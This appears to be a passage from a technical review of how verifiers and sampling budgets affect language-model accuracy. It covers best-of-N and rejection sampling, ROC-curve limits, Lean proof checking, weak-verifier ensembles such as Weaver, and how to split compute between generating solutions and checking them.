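Accounting for correlated errors mattered more. When Iyengar assumed that errors were independent, SPLIT's loss on MATH rose from 0.54 to 1.69 points. The same assumption overstated the benefit of mixing generators. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Combining them gained 1.6 points, whereas independent errors would have implied a gain of 5.

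Under the random selection rule, sampling can also stop as soon as the verifier accepts one solution, because the chance that the submission is correct is then a/s and further solutions cannot raise it. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in the success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

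### Best-of-N, rejection sampling and the ROC curve

Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold raises both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the strictest threshold, where t and f are usually both 0, to the most lenient, where both are 1.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that p and this curve fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N on a problem. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, even if they work differently.

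With unlimited draws, rejection sampling again has accuracy equal to the precision, a/s, and takes 1/s draws on average. Raising the threshold increases the number of draws and usually the accuracy. The verifier affects both only through the values of t and f at the chosen threshold.

Best-of-N depends on the whole curve. Consider a wrong solution whose score is higher than those of all but a share f of wrong solutions. Another random solution scores below it with probability

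ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t),

where t is the value on the curve at that f. The wrong solution wins if all N − 1 others score below it. Averaging over all possible values of f, and allowing any of the N solutions to be the wrong one that wins, gives

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)N ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

In this example, the generator has p = 0.4 and the verifier's curve joins four points with straight lines. As the threshold falls, (f, t) moves from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.8), then (1, 1). These points include the lenient and strict settings used earlier.

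| Average number of solutions | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 84% | 80% |
| 20 | 84% | 84% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold falls, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of solutions. Rejection sampling can stop early when it finds a good solution and draw more when the first ones are poor, whereas best-of-N always draws N solutions and has to submit one even if all of them are poor.

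Despite this advantage, rejection sampling lets the developer control the sample budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and the developer cannot know in advance how many draws a problem will need. The method is also hard to run in parallel, while best-of-N can generate and score all its solutions at once.

Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified don't contradict this, even though submitting the highest-scoring fix beat every fixed threshold with two or more attempts, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. Iyengar's threshold rule generated all the attempts, chose at random among those the verifier accepted, and failed if there were none. It lacked rejection sampling's two advantages, stopping early and continuing until the verifier accepts something.

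### The common limit and why small samples do not reveal it

With unlimited samples, the two methods reach the same accuracy. It depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its strictest end, which is the value of t/f as the threshold becomes very high. If this slope is m,

limit = mp/(mp + 1 − p).

This is the ceiling from before, with t/f measured only among the highest-scoring solutions. In the example, m is 0.4/0.05 = 8, so the ceiling is 84%. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

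Accuracy with few samples depends mostly on the other end of the curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. The table compares three verifiers whose curves are the same for f above 0.3 and differ at stricter thresholds. The generator again has p = 0.4.

| Behavior at strict thresholds | Rejection sampling, average of 2 solutions | Best-of-2 | Either method, unlimited solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
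| t/f stays at 2.7 | 64% | 52% | 64% |
| t/f rises to 8 | 64% | 54% | 84% |
| 60% of correct solutions outscore every wrong one | 64% | 56% | 100% |

No amount of data from rejection sampling that draws up to two solutions on average would be enough to distinguish these verifiers. Their best-of-2 accuracies differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this for best-of-N. Given any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any finite range of N and any margin of error, there is another verifier whose accuracy stays within that margin across the range but eventually reaches 100% as N grows.

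If the ROC curve need not be concave, the accuracy of another near match eventually falls to 0%. This happens when the verifier gives its very highest scores to wrong solutions, for example to a particular kind of persuasive mistake. A few samples rarely include such a solution, but with many samples one is usually selected. When the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as samples are added.

The theorem shows that accuracy at small N is not enough by itself to predict accuracy at larger N. A developer can measure the strict end of the ROC curve directly by labeling enough high-scoring solutions, and a forecaster might justify an assumption about its shape from similar verifiers.

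Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas on individual GSM8K questions, using 1,000 scored solutions to each. The predictions closely matched the simulated results, but both came from the same 1,000 solutions, so the match mainly confirms the mathematics. On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to N = 3 and diverged at larger N.

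They also compared two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and scored every solution from 0 to 10, and the final score was the average of five checks. On both sets, rejection sampling, limited to 25 draws, beat best-of-N when the average number of samples was low, and the difference disappeared as that number grew. The theorem covers single problems, and these results are evidence that its conclusion can also hold for averages.

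On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few samples, but a clear gap appeared with more. An experiment on verifier size can therefore show no benefit at a small sample budget and a substantial benefit at a larger one. The results of the size experiments described earlier may partly depend on how many candidates the researchers drew, which ranged from 16 to 100 in the tests that chose among a generator's solutions.

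The same limit may apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model whenever the verifier's score passes a threshold and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. They prove that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal trained model produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling from the original model. Its accuracy on a problem would then equal the verifier's precision at that threshold. Real training does not find this exact optimum, and what a model learns on one problem can carry over to others, which the theorem leaves out.

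### Exact checkers

When f is zero, the ceiling is 100% and the formula becomes

success = 1 − (1 − pt)^N.

Success then rises with coverage, but more slowly, because the verifier rejects some correct solutions. If it rejects half of them, the generator needs about twice as many samples to reach the same success rate on a hard problem.

Large sample budgets are most useful on very hard problems, where f also has to be smallest. If a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts every correct solution and one wrong solution in 1,000, the ceiling is only 50%. Raising the ceiling to 99% would require an f of about one in 100,000.

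Proof checkers such as Lean come close to being perfect verifiers. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean has had at least one bug that could have made it accept a false proof, but a proof it accepts is still far more reliable than one a language model has judged correct.

A large release of AI mathematics shows the value of such checks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

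About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found so far. Lean would not have accepted the broken argument as a complete formal proof.

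However, Lean checks only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, although it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the formal statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous.

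In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems (13%) did not state the paper's main result, so it would be wrong to count all 290 as fully checked. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

A specialist can easily compare the two statements when the theorem uses standard definitions, but the comparison is much harder when the definitions are new. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had managed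 to prove it.

Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code. A blogger who tried to check it ran out of memory, and the check took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A checker that runs out of resources cannot confirm a correct proof, which lowers t and leaves f unchanged.

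If experts fix the formal statement before sampling begins, a generator can make millions of attempts with almost no risk that Lean accepts a wrong one. If the generator also writes the statement, more attempts give it more chances to prove something easier than the problem it was given. A person or a language model then has to check that the statement matches the problem. If a language model does this, its t and f set the ceiling.

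## Measured curves of accuracy against the number of samples

With real verifiers, accuracy usually rises over the first few dozen samples and then levels off, often far below coverage. With some verifiers, it later falls. Strong verifiers keep improving accuracy up to about 100 samples, but the published curves are too short to predict accuracy at much larger sample budgets.

### Coverage without selection

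*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from open models. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority voting or reward models selected the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

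They found that for most models and tasks, coverage roughly follows

coverage = exp(aN^b),

where a and b are negative constants. The two MATH figures imply that b is about −0.54, so each tenfold increase in samples removes about 70% of the remaining failures. The fit was visibly worse in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

Coverage can overstate what a model can solve. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on one attempt and 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. A MATH solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, so many of these successes were probably lucky guesses. A good verifier might reject them because the reasoning would be wrong.

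When a program can check solutions, higher coverage means more solved problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. However, the same tests were used to select and grade the fixes, so wrong fixes that passed the tests would have counted as correct.

### Why the highest score can mislead

In their 2021 experiments on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues varied how many solutions a 6B verifier ranked for each problem. Accuracy increased with the number of solutions up to 400, then declined. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier was trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so its training data may have included few such solutions.

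For example, suppose 40% of a generator's solutions are correct, and the verifier scores each of them 8 out of 10. It gives most wrong solutions a 3, but it gives a 10 to persuasive mistakes, which make up 1% of all solutions. Best-of-N succeeds only if the sample contains a correct solution and no persuasive mistake. The alternative is to accept the first solution that scores at least 8.

| Solutions drawn (at most) | Submit the highest score | Accept the first score of 8 or more |
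|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |

Under the threshold rule, a new sample affects the result only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones. It can turn a failure into a success, but it cannot replace a correct answer that the verifier has already accepted. In best-of-N, a new sample replaces the current choice whenever the verifier scores it higher, so an incorrect solution can replace a correct one.

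Iyengar proves that success with a fixed threshold never falls as N grows. Best-of-N instead approaches the limit described earlier, which is zero in this example because every top-scoring solution is wrong. The threshold guarantee holds only if submitting nothing counts as a failure. If the system submits a rejected solution when the verifier accepts none, accuracy can fall with a verifier that is worse than chance. The guarantee also no longer holds if the threshold rises as the budget grows.

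*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes related theoretical work in which the average reward from best-of-N may not improve as N grows if coverage is limited. A variant of rejection sampling eased the problem.

Another remedy is to let several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer, so that a few wrong solutions with high scores can win only if they agree. Cobbe and colleagues found that it was best to let the top three to five vote when there were 100 solutions, and about the top 30 when there were 3,200. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) reports that, for generators with only 1.5 billion parameters, votes weighted by verifier scores beat both best-of-N and majority vote on AIME 2024 with eight or more samples.

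### Search that prunes unfinished solutions

A verifier can also guide the generator while it is still writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with beam search, which works as follows:

1. The generator writes several possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores them and keeps the best b.
3. The generator writes eight continuations of each survivor, and the verifier again keeps the best b overall.
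4. This repeats until there are b complete solutions.

They compared the coverage of these b solutions with that of b independent samples. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the verifiers were built from the same models. One kind of verifier, an outcome value model, estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would reach the right answer. The other, a process reward model, judged whether each step was correct.

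Search was more accurate than independent sampling with one solution but fell behind as the number of solutions grew. With the process reward model on GSM8K, search led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, was behind once there were 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. With the outcome value model on MATH, independent sampling overtook search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

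The table shows search's lead over independent sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
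| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training only on easier levels | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search generates about eight times as many steps per finished solution as independent sampling, so the comparison favors search. At equal computation, independent sampling would overtake search sooner, and some of search's early lead may come from the extra steps.

The reversal happens mainly because the verifier discards every promising path. Yu and colleagues tested unfinished solutions by having the generator complete each one 4 or 16 times, and called a path valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the searches that failed with the outcome value model, depending on the model and test, the generator had produced valid paths at every step, but the verifier had dropped them all at some point. In the remaining failures, the generator produced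 no valid path at some step.

When Yu and colleagues kept eight paths at each step but gave the verifier more candidates to choose from, coverage stayed flat or fell, even though more problems had a valid path among them. This resembles the decline in best-of-N, except that the verifier chooses wrongly before the solutions are finished. The surviving paths can also share early steps, so one early error can ruin all of them, whereas independent samples each start from scratch.

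Choosing paths at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be kept, relied less on the verifier's ranking and preserved a valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. Completing each path once and having the same verifier score the finished solution also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, so the verifier seems to judge finished solutions somewhat better than unfinished ones.

These results measure coverage, not the accuracy of a single submitted answer. A verifier would still have to choose among the independent solutions, so search could remain better for final accuracy even where its coverage is lower. Yu and colleagues did not vary the verifier's size, and they note that larger verifiers might prune fewer valid paths.

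### Combining many weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (June 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges. Averaging their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much more reliable than others. Measuring each one's reliability directly would take many labeled solutions, so Weaver estimates it from how often the verifiers agree.

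Weaver first converts every score to accept or reject. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to set thresholds and to estimate p, the share of solutions that are correct. It then drops some verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Suppose verifier i has true positive rate t_i and false positive rate f_i, and that verifiers err independently. How often verifiers i and j both accept a solution, minus how often they would do so by chance, is then

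c_ij = p(1 − p)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j).

With three verifiers, the reliability of the first follows from the three pairs:

(t_1 − f_1)² = c_12 × c_13 / (p(1 − p) × c_23).

For example, suppose p is 0.4 and the excess agreement is 0.048 between the first and second verifiers, 0.024 between the first and third, and 0.0192 between the second and third. Then t_1 − f_1 is 0.5. If the first verifier accepts half of all solutions, its true positive rate must be 80% and its false positive rate 30%. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and Weaver finds the rates that best fit all of them.

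Weaver then scores each solution by its odds of being correct. An acceptance by verifier i multiplies the odds by t_i/f_i, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t_i)/(1 − f_i), so more reliable verifiers have a larger effect on the score.

Weaver's calculation relies on the assumption that most verifiers are better than chance, because agreement alone cannot distinguish good verifiers from consistently wrong ones. It also overestimates the reliability of verifiers that share mistakes, because they agree more often. Pooling the questions makes this worse, because two verifiers that both accept solutions to easy questions will agree even if neither can tell right from wrong on any one question.

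Weaver nevertheless did well in tests with 100 samples per question. The table shows results averaged over MATH500, GPQA, college-level MMLU questions and MMLU-Pro. The last column shows how much of the gap between first-attempt accuracy and coverage Weaver closed.

| Generator and verifiers | First attempt | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, verifiers up to 72B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
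| Llama 3.1 8B, verifiers up to 8B | 47.2% | 57.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% | 45% |

The weaker 8B model has higher coverage than the 70B model, mainly because of GPQA, where they reached 95% and 81% respectively. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, and a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick every option. This inflates the distance the verifiers had to close for the 8B model. On MATH500, which is not multiple choice, Weaver closed 75% of the distance for the 70B model and 61% for the 8B model.

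Much of Weaver's advantage comes from identifying which verifiers are reliable. The reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard reached 78.2% on MATH500 with the 70B generator, barely above the accuracy of a first attempt. The best single reward model on that test reached 94.4%, one point more than Weaver, but a developer would need labels to identify it. On GPQA, the best single reward model reached only 58.4%, compared with 72.1% for Weaver, so combining verifiers also helped beyond what selecting the best one could achieve.

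### What Weaver's fitted curves predict

Weaver's developers also fitted a formula for accuracy as a function of N:

accuracy = L + (C − L) × exp(−ζN^(−α)) × (1 − (1 − h)^(N^γ)).

L is a floor and C is a ceiling. The term with ζ and α represents coverage and has the same form as the formula Brown and colleagues used. The developers derive it by assuming that problems vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. A small α means that many problems are nearly impossible for the generator, so coverage rises slowly. The last term represents the verifier's success in selecting a correct solution once one exists. In this term, h is the chance of success with one sample, and γ sets how quickly that chance grows with N.

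The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in each of Weaver's eight curves, one for each combination of test and generator. But the formula has six constants, so it can easily fit a smooth curve. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* covers values of N from 1 to 1,024, which gives only 11 points per curve if there is one for each doubling.

The fitted constants also do not measure what their names suggest. On MMLU-Pro with the 70B generator, a curve fitted to coverage alone has an α of 0.35, while the curve fitted to Weaver's accuracy has an α of 3. With an α of 3, the coverage term reaches 98% of its maximum after four samples, although measured coverage was still rising. Fixing ζ and α from the coverage data would have left fewer constants to adjust and made the fit a stronger test.

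Across the 24 curves for Weaver, majority vote and a simple average of verifiers, α is exactly 3 in 11 cases, and γ is exactly 0.5 or 2.5 in 14. These constants probably hit limits that the developers had set for the fitting procedure, so their values reflect those limits more than they reflect verification.

To test the formula's predictions, the developers refitted it to 90% of the data and predicted the rest. The errors were small, and Weaver's ceilings moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Two of the other curves were much less stable. In one of them, majority vote with the 8B generator on MMLU-Pro, the ceiling rose from 57% to 100%. The table shows what the two versions of that curve imply.

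| Number of samples | Fit to all the data | Fit to 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.6% | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 56.6% | 66.7% |

The two fits nearly agree at 100 samples but differ by 10 points at 10,000. Small errors on held-out data within or near the measured range are therefore weak evidence that a fit will be accurate far beyond it. More generally, the theorem by Dorner and colleagues shows that verifiers with almost identical accuracy at small N can have very different limits as N grows.

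The formula also cannot describe a decline like the one after 400 samples on GSM8K, because it never falls as N grows when its ceiling is above its floor. Weaver's fitted ceilings are more stable, but on GPQA with the 70B generator the ceiling is 67.3%, below the headline result of 72.1% with 100 samples. The curves and the headline results may come from different runs or settings.

The success formula, which models the verifier's errors, sometimes forecasts better than a fitted curve. Iyengar compared its predictions with power-law extrapolation. The formula was clearly better with a simulated verifier and for AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, and slightly better for programs checked by real tests. It had no advantage for coverage or when the system submitted the highest-scoring solution.

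### Verifier size and sample budget together

A better verifier should make additional samples more useful, because it is more likely to find the rare correct solution in a large set. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct tests of this. Its verifier checks each solution twice, once from the premises to the conclusion and once in reverse, and can run Python code. The final score is the average of the two checks.

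Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same solutions. The table shows best-of-N accuracy with three sizes of Qwen3 verifier on MATH500 and on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems.

| Test and verifier | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples | Change from 32 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 0.6B | 59.8% | 63.2% | 62.2% | +2.4 |
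| MATH500, 1.7B | 64.8% | 67.4% | 68.0% | +3.2 |
| MATH500, 4B | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% | +5.2 |
| Gaokao2023, 0.6B | 43.9% | 44.9% | 43.1% | −0.8 |
| Gaokao2023, 1.7B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 48.3% | +1.8 |
| Gaokao2023, 4B | 54.5% | 55.1% | 57.4% | +2.9 |

On both tests, larger verifiers gained more from the extra samples, and only the 4B verifier improved at every step. Dorner and colleagues had found a similar pattern on GSM8K.

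The differences are small, however, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. On MATH500, the gains of 2.4 and 5.2 points correspond to 12 and 26 problems. If 60 of the 500 problems switched between right and wrong as N increased, each gain would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the difference between them. The smallest verifier's loss on Gaokao2023 appears to be three problems.

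Training may also explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues say the verifiers in the size comparison had no special training, but the 4B results are identical to those they report elsewhere for their trained 4B verifier, so the table may compare one trained verifier with two untrained ones. When an ordinary Qwen3-4B model judged the same solutions without the two-way procedure, it gained 2.4 points on MATH500 between 32 and 128 samples and lost 0.3 points on Gaokao2023. These changes are almost the same as those for the 0.6B verifier in the table, so the steeper rise at 4B could come from the training and procedure instead of the size.

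Other verifiers in the study support this doubt. Over the same range, accuracy on MATH500 rose only 0.8 points with a 70B reward model but 5 points with a 7B process reward model from the Qwen family. With another process reward model, EurusPRM-Stage1, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 33.8% on MATH500 and from 70.0% to 62.5% on GSM8K. The generator's first attempts were right about 47% of the time on MATH500 and 81% on GSM8K, so the solutions this verifier scored highest were right less often than randomly chosen ones, and more samples gave wrong solutions more chances to get the top score. Isolating the effect of size would require training every verifier in the same way and repeating the comparison on several independent sets of solutions.

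## Dividing compute between more solutions and more checks

Curves of accuracy against the number of samples leave out the compute used for checking. A generative verifier's check can be longer than the solution itself, and some systems check every solution dozens of times. That compute could instead be used to generate more solutions for a majority vote. When researchers hold total compute fixed, voting tends to be more accurate at small budgets and checking at large ones. The crossover point depends on how much compute a check uses and how accurate the check is.

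### The cost of solving and checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used a simple formula for the cost. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Suppose one model writes S solutions and checks each of them V times. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a check takes T_V, the total is 2P(T_S × S + T_V × S × V) operations. Measured in units of one solution, this is

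C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Majority vote has V = 0 and costs S. The formula ignores the cost of reading a solution before checking it, so it slightly favors checking.

If a check is twice as long as a solution (λ = 2), a budget of 260 units allows 260 solutions without checks, 20 solutions with 6 checks each, or 4 solutions with 32 checks each. The table compares these choices on two invented problems. On the first, 40% of solutions reach the correct answer and 20% reach the most common wrong one. On the second, the two shares are reversed. The figures for checking show coverage, so they are upper limits.

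| How the budget is spent | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 260 solutions, majority vote | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| 20 solutions, 6 checks each | At most 100% | At most 99% |
| 4 solutions, 32 checks each | At most 87% | At most 59% |

On the first problem, checking can't improve on the vote. On the second, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win, so checking is the only useful way to spend the compute. But with a budget of 13 units, a developer would have to choose between 13 votes and a single solution with 6 checks, and checking a single solution doesn't help because there is no other solution to submit.

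### When checking overtakes voting

Singhi and colleagues tested four open models, each of which both wrote and checked the solutions. They fine-tuned the two smallest as verifiers on checks written by GPT-4o, which could see the reference solutions, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. The other two models checked solutions without fine-tuning. The researchers set λ to 2 for the fine-tuned verifiers and 1 for the others, based on the maximum allowed lengths rather than measured lengths. They submitted the solution with the highest average verifier score.

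Earlier comparisons had fixed the number of solutions instead of the compute, which made the fine-tuned 8B Llama model look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, it matched majority vote with a quarter as many solutions but used about 16 times as much compute, because each solution and its checks took 65 units. The table shows what Singhi and colleagues found when they counted all the compute and varied the number of checks. Every multiple is relative to the compute that majority vote needed.

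| Model | Test | Compute to match the vote | Reported gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double the accuracy, at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
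| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

The abstract gives the crossover as "up to 8×", but two of these results are higher. All the multiples are rough. Majority vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH, and when one curve is nearly flat, a difference of one percentage point can move the crossover by several doublings. The later gains are small, and the tests have few problems. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, and AIME 2025 has only 30, so a 2.5% gain on AIME is less than one problem.

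The finding that voting does better at low budgets and checking at high ones is better supported, because it held for every model. Checking also helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. With a better verifier, checking overtakes voting at a lower budget. The 8B verifier reached the same accuracy with up to 16 times less compute after fine-tuning.

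The best split also depends on the task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* found that more checking improved results faster than more searching on BrowseComp, but on xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, more searching helped substantially and more checking helped little.

### How the best split grows with the budget

Beyond the crossover, a developer still has to choose between more solutions and more checks per solution. Singhi and colleagues adapted a method from the Chinchilla study of pre-training:

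1. Measure accuracy on MATH for many combinations of S and V, up to 128 of each (64 for the 70B model).
2. For each S, plot accuracy against total compute as V increases, and smooth the curve.
3. At each budget, find the S whose curve is highest.
4. Fit a power law, S ∝ C^a, to these best values.
5. Repeat the procedure for the number of checks to obtain V ∝ C^b.

The last two columns of the table show what the fitted exponents imply when the budget grows tenfold.

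| Model | a (solutions) | b (checks per solution) | Growth in solutions | Growth in checks per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9 times | 2.7 times |

In all three models, the best number of solutions grows faster than the best number of checks per solution as the budget increases, but the growth rates differ between models. Suppose the best split at some budget is 20 solutions with 6 checks each. At a hundred times that budget, the Llama-3.1-8B exponents give about 280 solutions with 36 checks each, while the Qwen exponents give about 630 with 26.

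The two exponents also depend on each other. When each solution gets many checks, C is close to λSV, so a and b must add up to about 1. The fitted pairs add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. A sum above 1 is possible while checks are few and writing solutions still takes a large share of the budget, but not as the budget keeps growing. For the 70B model, a tenfold increase in budget would eventually have to cover 13 times as many checks.

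This result has a formula with fitted constants, so it comes close to being a scaling law in compute, but it predicts the best way to divide a budget, not the resulting accuracy. Singhi and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and did not test it on larger budgets or a held-out model. For the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, they compared accuracy at several budgets but fitted no exponents, so it is unknown whether the same split suits reasoning models. The rule also gives every problem the same split. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) instead treats the choice between another solution and another check as one to make during the search.

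### Two hundred solutions with fifty checks each

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, ICML 2025) used a much larger budget. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each one up to 50 times. In every check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. On every test except AIME, a first round of 10 checks removed weak solutions to save compute. If the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

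The table shows how many problems each method solved in a single run, along with the coverage of the 200 solutions.

| Test | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Checking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

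This comparison fixed the number of solutions, so checking used far more compute than the vote. But voting over more solutions would probably not have closed the gap. A vote over 1,000 solutions did about as well as one over 200 on all four tests, and on AIME a vote over 10,000 did no better than one over 50.

One AIME problem illustrates why. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the best-scoring wrong answer passed 76% and the most common wrong answer passed 36%.

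Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure would generate about 130 million tokens per problem, at a cost of about $650. The first round of checks reduces this to $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduces it to $12. By their estimate, the Flash version costs about as much as a vote over 500 solutions, which allows a rough comparison with voting. It solved 7 AIME problems and 84 LiveBench Reasoning problems, compared with 3 and 73 for a vote over 1,000 solutions. It did slightly worse than that vote on MATH (456 against 460) and LiveBench Math (119 against 120).

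Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of solutions and the number of checks separately, across a grid of budgets, and found the largest gains when both increased. They describe the trend on AIME as a power law, but they report no exponent, and 15 problems are too few to distinguish a power law from other curves.

### Better selection from a larger pool

Zhao and colleagues report that a verifier selects more accurately from a larger pool of candidate solutions, even when the number of checks per candidate stays the same and the larger pool contains more wrong solutions. They call this implicit scaling. To separate the verifier's choice from the rise in coverage, they measured accuracy only on problems where at least one candidate was correct.

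One proposal is that correct solutions vary in quality. Some reach the right answer with a gap or a minor slip, and the verifier may score them lower. A larger pool of solutions is more likely to include a flawless one, which the verifier can easily identify as correct.

This does not require the verifier to judge individual solutions more accurately. The next table uses the invented verifier from the earlier comparison of best-of-N and rejection sampling, with a generator that is right 40% of the time. The verifier's ROC curve is the same in every row.

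| Solutions drawn | Best-of-N accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy when a correct solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 54% | 64% | 84% |
| 5 | 72% | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 80% | 99% | 81% |
| 20 | 84% | 100% | 84% |

With one solution, the last column must be 100% because the only candidate is the correct one. It falls as the pool gains wrong solutions, then rises because this verifier gives its highest scores mostly to correct solutions. A fixed verifier can therefore produce implicit scaling. A verifier that gave its highest scores to persuasive mistakes would instead produce a decline, like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 solutions.

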